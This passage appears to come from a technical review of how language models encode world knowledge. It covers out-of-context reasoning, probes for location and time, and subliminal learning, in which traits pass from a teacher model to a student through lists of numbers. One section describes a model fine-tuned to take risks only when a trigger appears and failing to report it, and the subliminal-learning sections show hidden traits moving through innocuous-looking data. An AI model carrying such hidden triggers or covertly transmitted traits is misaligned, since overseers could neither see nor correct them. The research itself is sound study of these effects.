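Paris, for example, is about 3,200 kilometres from Cairo and 2,500 from Moscow, but so is a spot in the desert of central Uzbekistan. The distance to New York is enough to tell them apart, because New York is about 5,800 kilometres from Paris and 9,900 from the Uzbek spot. Any third city would work unless it lies on the great circle through Cairo and Moscow, since the two candidates are mirror images across that circle. With 500 distances, the random errors largely cancel out, and an exact calculation would locate the city to within ten or twenty kilometres.

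The calculation produces a point near 48.9° north and 2.4° east, but no name. The model learned in pretraining that Paris is there, that it is in France, and that people in France eat boeuf bourguignon. It also needs pretraining to locate Cairo and Moscow. A network trained from random weights might learn to predict some of the distances, but it could not choose the right dish.

### Where the model failed

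When the coded city was Ankara, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. Ankara is about as far from Istanbul as Paris is from London, roughly 350 kilometres, so lack of precision can't be the whole explanation. Treutlein and colleagues attribute the errors to a strong bias from pretraining towards well-known cities. They chose five famous cities for that reason, so the 56% comes from favourable cases.

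The models also did much worse at predicting distances under 2,000 kilometres, including the distance from the coded place to the real city it stood for. They had probably never learned to give such short distances for these codes. A model could therefore identify City 50337 as Paris and still give the wrong distance between the two. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 both at predicting distances and at answering questions in words. Its error for distant cities was about 180 kilometres.

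### Describing a function after seeing its outputs

In another of the study's five tasks, each code name stood for a simple function, such as x + 14 or the remainder after dividing x by 2. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the output of 19 functions for whole numbers between −99 and 98, from about 13 examples for each combination of function and input. Its training data did not define any of the functions.

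Afterwards the model could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, but it struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition. It could also work backwards from an output to the input. To check that the functions weren't just familiar from pretraining, the researchers tried larger constants, and the model still handled x + 883. It had more trouble combining functions, and beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one learned function to the result of another.

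A harder version removed the code names. The model trained on outputs from a mixture of two functions and then had to pick the right pair from a list. It did better than the baseline, but poorly in absolute terms. A code name may help by giving the model a fixed place in the input to attach what it learns.

These tasks show that a model can put into words what it learned from numbers without drawing on facts about the world. The model needed its earlier skill with arithmetic and code, but no knowledge of places or objects. Only the city experiment tests world knowledge.

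### A nearly constant vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in a newer model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. They used the city and function tasks and two tasks about risk. In one, the model learned to always take the risky option, or always the safe one, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In the other, it learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

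They propose that fine-tuning mostly adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + v

If v moves the hidden state of "City 12345" to where later layers process it as Tokyo, those layers can use what the model has already learned about Tokyo to compute its distance from Sydney, name its country or choose a local dish. Training on distances alone would then be enough to improve the answers about country and food.

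To test this, Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the city and function tasks and the first risk task, these vectors nearly all lay along the same line, although their size and sign could vary. They then trained only the vector v instead of LoRA, adding it only at the tokens of the code name in the city and function tasks. On all three tasks, v did at least as well as LoRA.

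The explanation is less complete for cities than for risk. The words most closely associated with the vector for safe behaviour included "cautious" and "lowering", while those for the Tokyo vector had no visible connection to Tokyo. The average difference between the hidden states of the real name and the code name worked as v in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from it. Training with a different random seed also produced a different vector. Many different changes can apparently make a code name work like the real name, so we can't conclude that the model found one stored "Tokyo" direction.

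The study also shows that the original result depends on the kind of fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on all layers, Gemma almost completely failed the questions in words about cities and functions. Training a single layer worked for functions at many of the early layers, but for Tokyo only around layers 14 to 16. The researchers suggest that training fewer weights prevents overfitting. No method made the model report its own behaviour in the trigger task. Their tests do not cover the unnamed mixture of functions, which has no code name to add the vector to.

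### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In the city task, anyone with a globe could work out the answer from the distances. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger result, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

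Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 lists of numbers. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the student model mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers when its prompts in training and testing began with Qwen's standard instructions. The figure rose to as much as 97.9% when those instructions named ChatGPT instead of Qwen. As in the city task, the student learned from numbers and the effect appeared in words, but here a person could not have inferred the trait by reading the lists.

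Early experiments found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared start helps. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it for a single training step. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared start, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs that the student copies change with each weight. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about JΔ. The student's first step towards matching them is

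student's step = c · JᵀJΔ

where c is a positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · (student's step) = c · |JΔ|²

which can't be negative.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, which rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 0.5 for each unit of the second. The teacher's training raised only the second weight, by 2, so the teacher's output rose by 1. Training the student to match this output raises its first weight twice as much as its second. The change to the first weight is unnecessary, but the second weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's. If the second weight affects which animal the model prefers, the student's preference changes too.

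The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Teacher and student must start from the same weights. Otherwise their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, and J differs between them.
- The teacher's change must affect the outputs that the student copies. If the output in the example ignored the second weight, the student would learn nothing about it.
- The changes must be small enough for J to stay nearly constant.
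- For the student's step to improve its score on the trait itself, the teacher must have learned the trait through a small gradient step on that score.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the cat experiment, because an instruction in the prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. Its guarantee also applies only to the student's first training step. But it doesn't require the copied outputs to be related in meaning to the trait.

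### Two output heads on one backbone

The setting closest to a density model with two heads is a small image classifier. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse a network with a task head, which recognizes handwritten digits, and an extra head with no assigned purpose. The teacher trains only its task head and backbone. The student then learns to match only the teacher's extra head, on images of random noise. For one teacher step and one student step, the change in the student's task outputs is roughly

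change = −k · MMᵀ · (gradient of the teacher's task loss)

where k is positive and M measures how strongly the two heads are linked through the backbone. The teacher's training changes the extra outputs through this link, and the student's training passes the change back through the same link. Because M appears twice, the result can't point against the direction that improves the task. If the two networks had different starting weights, the two links would differ and the guarantee would disappear. It also weakens over many steps, because the links change during training and other training images interfere.

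Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested full training runs. They trained a student to match three extra outputs on noise, and never trained it on a digit or its label. Over 100 runs, it recognized 55% of handwritten digits on average, against 10% for guessing. The gradient for matching the extra outputs overlapped only slightly with the gradient for recognizing digits (average cosine 0.0075), but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part at each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The theorem's mechanism therefore explains nearly all of the effect in this network, even beyond the first step.

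Transfer is weaker when the copied outputs contain less information. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while still reading digits correctly. They then trained students to match only the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. Students that were very small fully connected networks picked up some of the confusion, but students with either of two convolutional designs, a type commonly used for images, picked up practically none.

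### What the student of a language model learns

For language models, researchers disagree about the mechanism. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the mechanism is again a single vector. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's hidden states in roughly one direction, and the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, almost none of the trait reached the student. The vector's effect when added to the original model also predicted which traits would transfer. For four animals, the vector did not change the model's stated preference, and students did not learn to prefer any of them.

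Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found this pattern only in some students. When they gave the teacher its trait by adding a vector, the student's hidden states shifted along that vector, most strongly at the layer where they had added it. When they used an instruction instead, the student acquired the preference but showed no such shift. The comparison is not quite fair, because the reference vector came from prompts such as "Tell me about cats" and not from the instruction, so a student could copy the instruction's effect without matching that vector. However, the researchers also failed to train a single vector on the lists from instructed teachers, which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account.

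A second disagreement concerns LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. With Qwen's standard instructions, the rate for wolves was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also usually required the student to have the same instructions in training and testing. When the researchers removed the standard instructions at test time, the rate at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and they argue that it needs an optimizer such as Adam.

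*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) contradicts both claims. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, transfer occurred with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. LoRA and Adam therefore can't be necessary in general, though they may matter in larger models trained for chat. Training the students longer increased transfer but made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

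### Whether the numbers carry meaning

A teacher model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe call such a link semantic. They argue that most of the transfer from teacher to student comes from arbitrary links, which exist only because of how a particular network's weights happened to turn out. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on semantic links, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

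This is good evidence that arbitrary links can carry a trait, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show these links account for all of the transfer in an unaltered model. Noise might also make a model's preferences easier to change by any kind of training. Fine-tuning the noisy and original models on explicit statements of preference would test that.

Tang and colleagues tested which property of the lists carries the trait. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then replaced every number in lists from an unbiased model with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists kept none of the teacher's ordering or its responses to particular prompts. They still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B. Most of the signal in OLMo-1B must therefore depend on something else,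 such as the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

The same study tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. The Pythia models in the table have the same architecture but differ in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining text, or both. The second column gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The third gives the median increase among those students only, so it overstates the typical effect.

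| Teacher and student | Students above all controls (%) | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |

Sharing weights makes transfer much stronger and more reliable, but it isn't necessary, since some transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Neither the theorem nor an account based only on accidents of one network's weights predicts this. Some of the link between numbers and animals must be common to separately trained models, whether through meaning or through similar patterns in how they use numbers. Tang and colleagues also found that the ability to pass on a trait and the ability to acquire one develop separately during pretraining, with some early versions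 of a model passing on traits well but acquiring them poorly.

Meaning affects which traits the student acquires. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher with one trait changed the student's probability of naming each of 30 related traits. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 cases a trait from the same group, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region, gained more. The teacher and student always started from the same model.

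These results conflict with the strongest version of the non-semantic account, in which similar instructions need not produce similar lists. But both findings can hold if "emerald" and "green" shift the teacher's hidden states in similar directions. The two words could then change its choice of numbers in similar ways, even if the link between each direction and the numbers is arbitrary. Consistent with this explanation, Zhao and Zhong found that instructions that changed the number probabilities in similar ways tended to produce similar preferences in students, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.63 across four kinds of trait.

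### Shared weights and world knowledge

Subliminal learning shows that training on numbers can change a model's words because the same weights produce both, but not that the model used knowledge of the world to produce the numbers. The student could describe cats before it trained on the number lists, and the experiments measured only which animal it preferred afterwards. The effect also occurred in the digit classifiers, which had no pretraining.

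If a density model became more likely to name Lyon as its favourite city after training on numbers, shared weights alone could explain the change. Correctly naming the country of Place 417 would be better evidence that the model can put what it learned into words, provided the answer can be worked out only by combining the training data with facts from pretraining, and the model gives different answers for towns with other codes. Failing this test would be much weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone. For example, GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul, although its pretraining text almost certainly described both.

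## Reading world knowledge from the activations

When GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul, it may still have encoded the right location in its hidden states. Outside researchers can't check this because the model is closed, but they can test an open model by fitting a linear probe to its hidden states at place names.

### A probe as a numeric head

To build a probe for location, a researcher runs thousands of place names through the network and collects the hidden states in a table A, with one row per place and one column per number in the hidden state. A second table, Y, holds the true latitudes and longitudes. Ridge regression, the usual method, chooses the weights W that minimize

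‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error and the second penalizes large weights. The solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. If each hidden state were a single number a, the formula would reduce to w = Σay / (Σa² + λ). For two places with a = 1 and a = 2 and latitudes 10 and 20 degrees north of the equator, w is 50/(5 + λ). With λ = 0 the weight is 10 and the fit is perfect, while λ = 5 halves the weight. The penalty is useful because a real hidden state has thousands of numbers, enough for an unrestrained probe to fit accidents of the training places.

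The column of W for latitude has the same role as w in the scalar head, ŷ = w · r + b. A latitude probe is therefore a numeric head on a frozen language model, except that r usually comes from a middle layer. If the probe is accurate for places it was not fitted on, it shows that a number about the world can be read from the network without generating text. The place name still enters as text, so the result applies only to the output.

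A failed probe shows much less, because a larger head may extract what a linear one misses, as in Su and Lease's comparison.

### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted such probes to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used three sets of places and three sets of items with dates: historical figures with their years of death, creative works with their release dates, and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. For each place or item, they took the hidden state at the last token of the name or headline.

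They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for. An R² of 0.91 means that the probe's total squared error is 9% of what it would be if every answer were the average. If latitudes had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the typical error would be 6 degrees, or about 660 kilometres. The table gives R² on new items for probes of a layer 60% of the way through each network.

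| Data | Items | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

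Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which fits the earlier evidence that a network identifies its input well before it prepares an output. Larger models did better on every dataset. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved the results little or made them worse. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, so the information seems to be present whenever the name appears. Putting ten random tokens before the name, however, lowered accuracy.

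The New York results matter most for a model that predicts the population density of a street. Many of the buildings and bridges in that dataset are obscure, and even the largest model's hidden states indicated their locations only roughly. A model that represents the position of Lyon well can still represent the position of a street in Lyon poorly.

### Whether the probe supplies the map

A probe can reach a high R² even if the model has no map. Suppose the model's hidden states contain only one feature per country, which is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. The researcher's probe can give the feature for France a weight of 46 and the feature for Norway a weight of 62, and it will then place every French town at 46 degrees north. Scores on new places would be high because most of the variation in latitude lies between countries, but the geography would have come from the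 coordinates used to fit the probe.

A researcher can check a probe with a control task, which replaces the true latitudes with random ones. A probe that fits the random values closely is flexible enough to memorize its training data. Testing on new places already rules out plain memorization of names, since nothing could predict a random latitude for a place the probe had not seen. The probe could still have learned one latitude per country, and to rule that out the researcher has to leave whole countries out of the training data.

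Gurnee and Tegmark did this, and measured each prediction's error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the 70-billion-weight model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. For places in New York, leaving out the borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, not much better than chance. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

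The probes tended to put an unseen country in roughly the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the model has learned a spatial arrangement and the probe has memorized how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of membership features could give a similar result. For example, if the hidden state for a Norwegian town marks it as Scandinavian, a probe fitted on Swedish and Danish towns would place it in the north even if the model had no finer map.

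### How much word associations explain

Even if the information comes from the model, it might only be a record of which words appear together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors. Each vector represents one word as a fixed list of 300 numbers, computed from the words that occur near that word in a large collection of text. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, without using a network to process the name, and fitted the same kind of probe to these averages for the same places and historical figures.

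The word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama 2. For year of death, they reached 0.42 to 0.57. Barenholtz found that most of the language model's advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, both the word vectors and the language models ordered items poorly.

Some of the remaining gap came from ambiguous names. Two people who share a name get the same average of word vectors, so a separate vector for each Wikipedia article is needed to distinguish them. These static article vectors matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. The comparison included only the 89% of places and 63% of figures that had an article vector. It also gave the static method each item's identity, which the language models had to infer from the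 name.

Word associations can carry a map because nearby places appear together in text more often. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the assumption that the probability of two words appearing near each other depends on the distance between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

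If C is 3 for two neighbouring cities, their names occur together three times as often as they would by chance. The researchers prove that word vectors learned from such statistics vary in waves along the underlying line or map, with the longest waves strongest. A linear probe can recover position from these waves, and each additional wave makes its estimate more accurate. For example, suppose the places lie on a line from −1 to 1 and the vectors contain the waves sin(πx/2) and sin(3πx/2). For a place at 0.5, the best linear probe estimates 0.57 from the first wave alone and 0.51 from both.

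Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors and in the hidden states of large language models. The names of the months, for instance, form a circle. The circle survived even when they removed the statistics from every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. Words such as "snow" and "harvest" can still place January and September on the circle.

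This result weakens the usual contrast between surface statistics and a model of the world. The statistics have this form because cities have positions and seasons follow one another, so a network that compresses the statistics will recover some of the geography. A latitude probe can therefore succeed even if the model doesn't understand much about places. For the density model, a practical control is to attach the same numeric head to static word vectors. If that predicts density nearly as well, the language model contributes mostly word associations, though these are still information about the world that came from pretraining text.

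### Probes on newer and fine-tuned models

Most of this evidence comes from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and from models that had not been fine-tuned to output numbers. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, before and after tuning on a geographic task. A small neural network predicted latitude and longitude from the hidden states of five layers. Its predictions were more accurate for every tuned model than for the same model before tuning.

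Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to make location harder to read. But the training supplied information about location, either as coordinates in text or as continuous vectors, so the improvement could reflect new learning instead of preserved knowledge. Continuous vectors did at least as well as written coordinates. In GPT-OSS, the hidden states formed coherent regions on the map after training with the vectors, but not after training with written coordinates. To measure retention, a researcher would have to fine-tune on a task that gives no coordinates and probe places that the task leaves out.

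The results also depend on the kind of probe. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates of points of interest but that a nonlinear one was more accurate, which was not the case for Llama 2. A linear probe trained to predict the distance between two places from their combined hidden states reached an R² of only 0.20.

The model could still have had the positions despite that low score, because a linear probe can't compute distance in general, even from perfect coordinates. Two towns at kilometre 2 and kilometre 8 of a straight road are 6 kilometres apart in whichever order the probe receives them, so a linear formula must weight the two positions equally to give the same answer for both orders. Its output then depends only on the sum of the positions, which is 10, so it gives the same distance for two towns that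 are both at kilometre 5 and therefore 0 kilometres apart. A feed-forward layer in the model could compute the distance.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

To learn whether later layers depend on a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, did this with DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two language models with 1.5 and 1.3 billion weights. They fitted probes for the latitude and longitude of cities, then used the probes' gradients to edit the hidden states of city names so that the decoded position moved closer to the true location or further from it.

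With a linear probe and squared error, the edit to a hidden state h for latitude has the form

new h = h − ε · 2(ŷ − y)w

where ŷ is the decoded latitude, y is the latitude the researcher wants and ε sets the size of the step. This is the same gradient that trains the backbone under a scalar head, but here it changes one hidden state and leaves the weights alone.

Edits towards a city's true position improved the accuracy of a separate classifier that identified the city's country from the last layer, while edits away from it reduced that accuracy. The models' own predictions of the next word, such as the name of the country, changed in the same way. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models use an internal model of space.

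The experiment shows that later layers respond to these directions, but it is not enough to conclude that the language model has a spatial model. If the probe's weights are a sum of country features, an edit along w changes those features directly, which would improve the answer about the country even without a map. A stricter test would edit the activations to move a city within its own country and check whether the model's answers about the nearest large town or the local climate changed to match.

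Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's. When they fixed one such neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values, the model changed its prediction for the decade of a famous song, film and book. Setting another neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting sentences about geography. The largest effect in the texts they examined was in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, where the loss on the word "Europe" rose by 1.97, so its probability fell to about a seventh. The neuron may also have other functions.

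The vector that Wang and colleagues trained to make a code name work like "Tokyo" is also causal evidence. But the vector reproduced the whole effect of the name, so it doesn't show that the hidden state represents location separately.

An engineer can test the density model more directly by changing its hidden states. After fine-tuning, she would use places outside the training data to find a direction in the hidden states that separates large cities from villages. She would then shift the hidden state for an unfamiliar town along that direction, toward the large-city end. If the predicted density rises, and equally large shifts in random directions have little effect, the numeric output depends on the information encoded in that direction.

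### What a model can report and what it computes with

*Revealing economic facts: LLMs know more than they say* (2025) estimates economic variables with a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states. This is a direct example of a numeric head on a frozen backbone.

However, comparing a probe with a model's written answers can exaggerate how much the answers leave out. The probe trains on correct values, so it learns the unit, scale and average, which the model may not have when it answers in words. Suppose a model's written estimates of population density rank 500 towns perfectly but are all three times too high. A probe would have a much smaller error, even though the hidden states contain no more information about the ranking than the written estimates do. A fair comparison would adjust the written answers using the same correct values that the probe trained on.

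The gap that Yuchi and colleagues found for written numerals is harder to explain in this way, because the question was only which of two numbers was larger. But the probe, unlike the model, was trained on examples of this comparison. Neither result shows that the model uses the extra information in its computation. Showing that would require intervening on the activations.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

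A network can make excellent predictions, and use its internal features to make them, without representing the law behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions, until it predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

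F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

For the planets of our own solar system, the network was given the true force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, a search for the formula that best described the network's answers produced a different formula for each of five samples, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

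That comparison favours the simple method, because a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the masses, but the recovered law was still wrong.

The same weakness appeared more generally when the network was fine-tuned on 100 small datasets, each with a different target computed from the planets' true state. A network that relied on that state should give similar answers for similar states in every dataset. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

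Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame details of the original network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. The bins started with unrelated random vectors, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on the trained vectors recovered position with an R² of only 0.86. In a simpler experiment with waves, doubling the number of bins meant that the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. An engineer who adds new bin tokens to a language model faces the same need for more data.

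Liu and colleagues then trained networks on continuous coordinates. When a network received the previous 100 positions as input, its activations gave the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When a network received only two positions, its activations gave the force better than the dimensions of the ellipse, and R² for the force rose to about 0.999. The network with the longer input predicted orbits more accurately, so fitting an ellipse was the better strategy for its task.

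The high score for force is less impressive than it looks. For short time steps, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 · current position + previous position) / (time step)²

A network that takes two positions as input and outputs the next can therefore pass the probe for the force's components just by keeping all three positions readable. Liu and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their networks to output forces, so they haven't shown that these networks would pass the original test.

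Networks trained only on orbits are limited evidence about language models. Their training data contained no statement of Newton's law and no word for force, so fine-tuning on forces couldn't connect the new numbers to any earlier text about force. A language model's training data states the law many times, and a prompt that names the quantity can make the connection. The orbit networks also didn't need to represent force, because the shape of the ellipse was enough for accurate predictions.

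Vafa and colleagues tested three general language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions from a solar system, with the force for ten of them, and asked it to predict the force for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, didn't fine-tune them, and used only five solar systems.

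Their experiments with the board game Othello show that pretraining can help even when a network represents its subject incompletely. When they took a network trained to predict legal moves and fine-tuned it to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had kept the distinctions needed to predict legal moves. Yet on a new task, judging which colour had more pieces, a pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from random weights. A density model could likewise benefit a great deal from pretraining even if it represented only the differences between towns that mattered for predicting text.

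### Competing accounts of what is represented

The most ambitious account is that a language model stores facts in a form that doesn't depend on language. The hidden state at "Lyon" would hold the city's position as a quantity that the model could use to write a sentence, give a distance or estimate a density. Results from probes support part of this account. A probe fitted without a whole category of places, such as natural landmarks, still worked for that category, although the average error for the largest Llama 2 model rose from 0.113 to 0.147. The city experiment in *Connecting the Dots* also shows that training on distances can change a model's answers in words. Both results suggest that the information is independent of any one kind of output, but they don't show that it is independent of the text the model learned it from.

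A second account comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024), which proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network trains on images and another on text. The evidence comes from comparing which items different networks represent as similar. If the hypothesis is right, the structure that survives fine-tuning would depend less on the quirks of one model or of human language.

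For models of text, Karkada and colleagues offer a more modest explanation: any network that learns the same co-occurrence statistics should form similar shapes. But convergence is far from complete. In an earlier experiment, reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different preferences after identical training. Two networks can encode the same location for Lyon and still rank the same two answers differently.

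The most cautious account is that a model learns whatever associations its task requires, not a unified model of the world. The orbit and Othello networks fit this description well. So does a language model that places towns in the right country but orders them poorly within it. Even on this account, pretrained knowledge can help a model predict numbers. An association between "Villeurbanne" and words about apartment blocks and tram lines can improve a density estimate even if the model has no internal map. But such a model should be less reliable for unusual places, where the associations are misleading.

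### What text leaves out

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that the source of a model's knowledge limits what it can know, however well it represents that knowledge. A description of measurements usually omits most of them. For example, "Losses rose sharply last year" doesn't contain the monthly figures, and no model that sees only that sentence can recover them.

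They state the limit as a bound on errors. Suppose a question has m possible answers and the description leaves η bits of uncertainty about the correct one. Then any model that works from the description has

probability of error ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

The density scale from 0.0 to 9.9 has 100 possible answers. If everything written about a town leaves 16 of them equally likely, η is 4 bits and the bound is 3/6.63, so at least 45% of answers must be wrong. The formula doesn't include model size or the amount of computation, so Vandeventer and colleagues reject the reply that larger models will solve the problem.

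The bound is correct, but it counts only exact answers. If the 16 possible values run from 7.0 to 8.5 in steps of 0.1, a model that always answers 7.75 is never exactly right, but its average error is only 0.4. That is good enough for many numerical tasks. The argument is strongest where small differences matter, as in setting insurance reserves or drug doses.

It also assumes that the description is the model's only source. Pretraining text includes tables, price lists and census figures, so it contains some of the original measurements. The engineer's fine-tuning examples and the distances in the prompt add more measurements. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that fine-tuning doesn't change the habits a model formed on prose, that its outputs are still random samples, and that nobody can trace those outputs to particular records. The second point doesn't apply to a scalar head, which draws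 no samples. The other two are reasonable concerns about using such a model for important decisions, but they don't follow from the bound. All three researchers are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio and have been developing the alternative the paper recommends.

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) derives related limits for the meaning of an utterance, which apply to any representation of the text, including a language model's hidden states. Part of a speaker's meaning depends on the situation outside the text, so no probe can recover that part from the words alone. If someone says "the blue one" while pointing at a shelf, the exact shade is missing from the sentence and from every vector computed from it.

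These are limits on what the model could have learned in pretraining. If nobody wrote about a particular village, a density model has no stored facts about it to keep, so it has to base its estimate on the prompt, the fine-tuning examples and what it learned about similar places.
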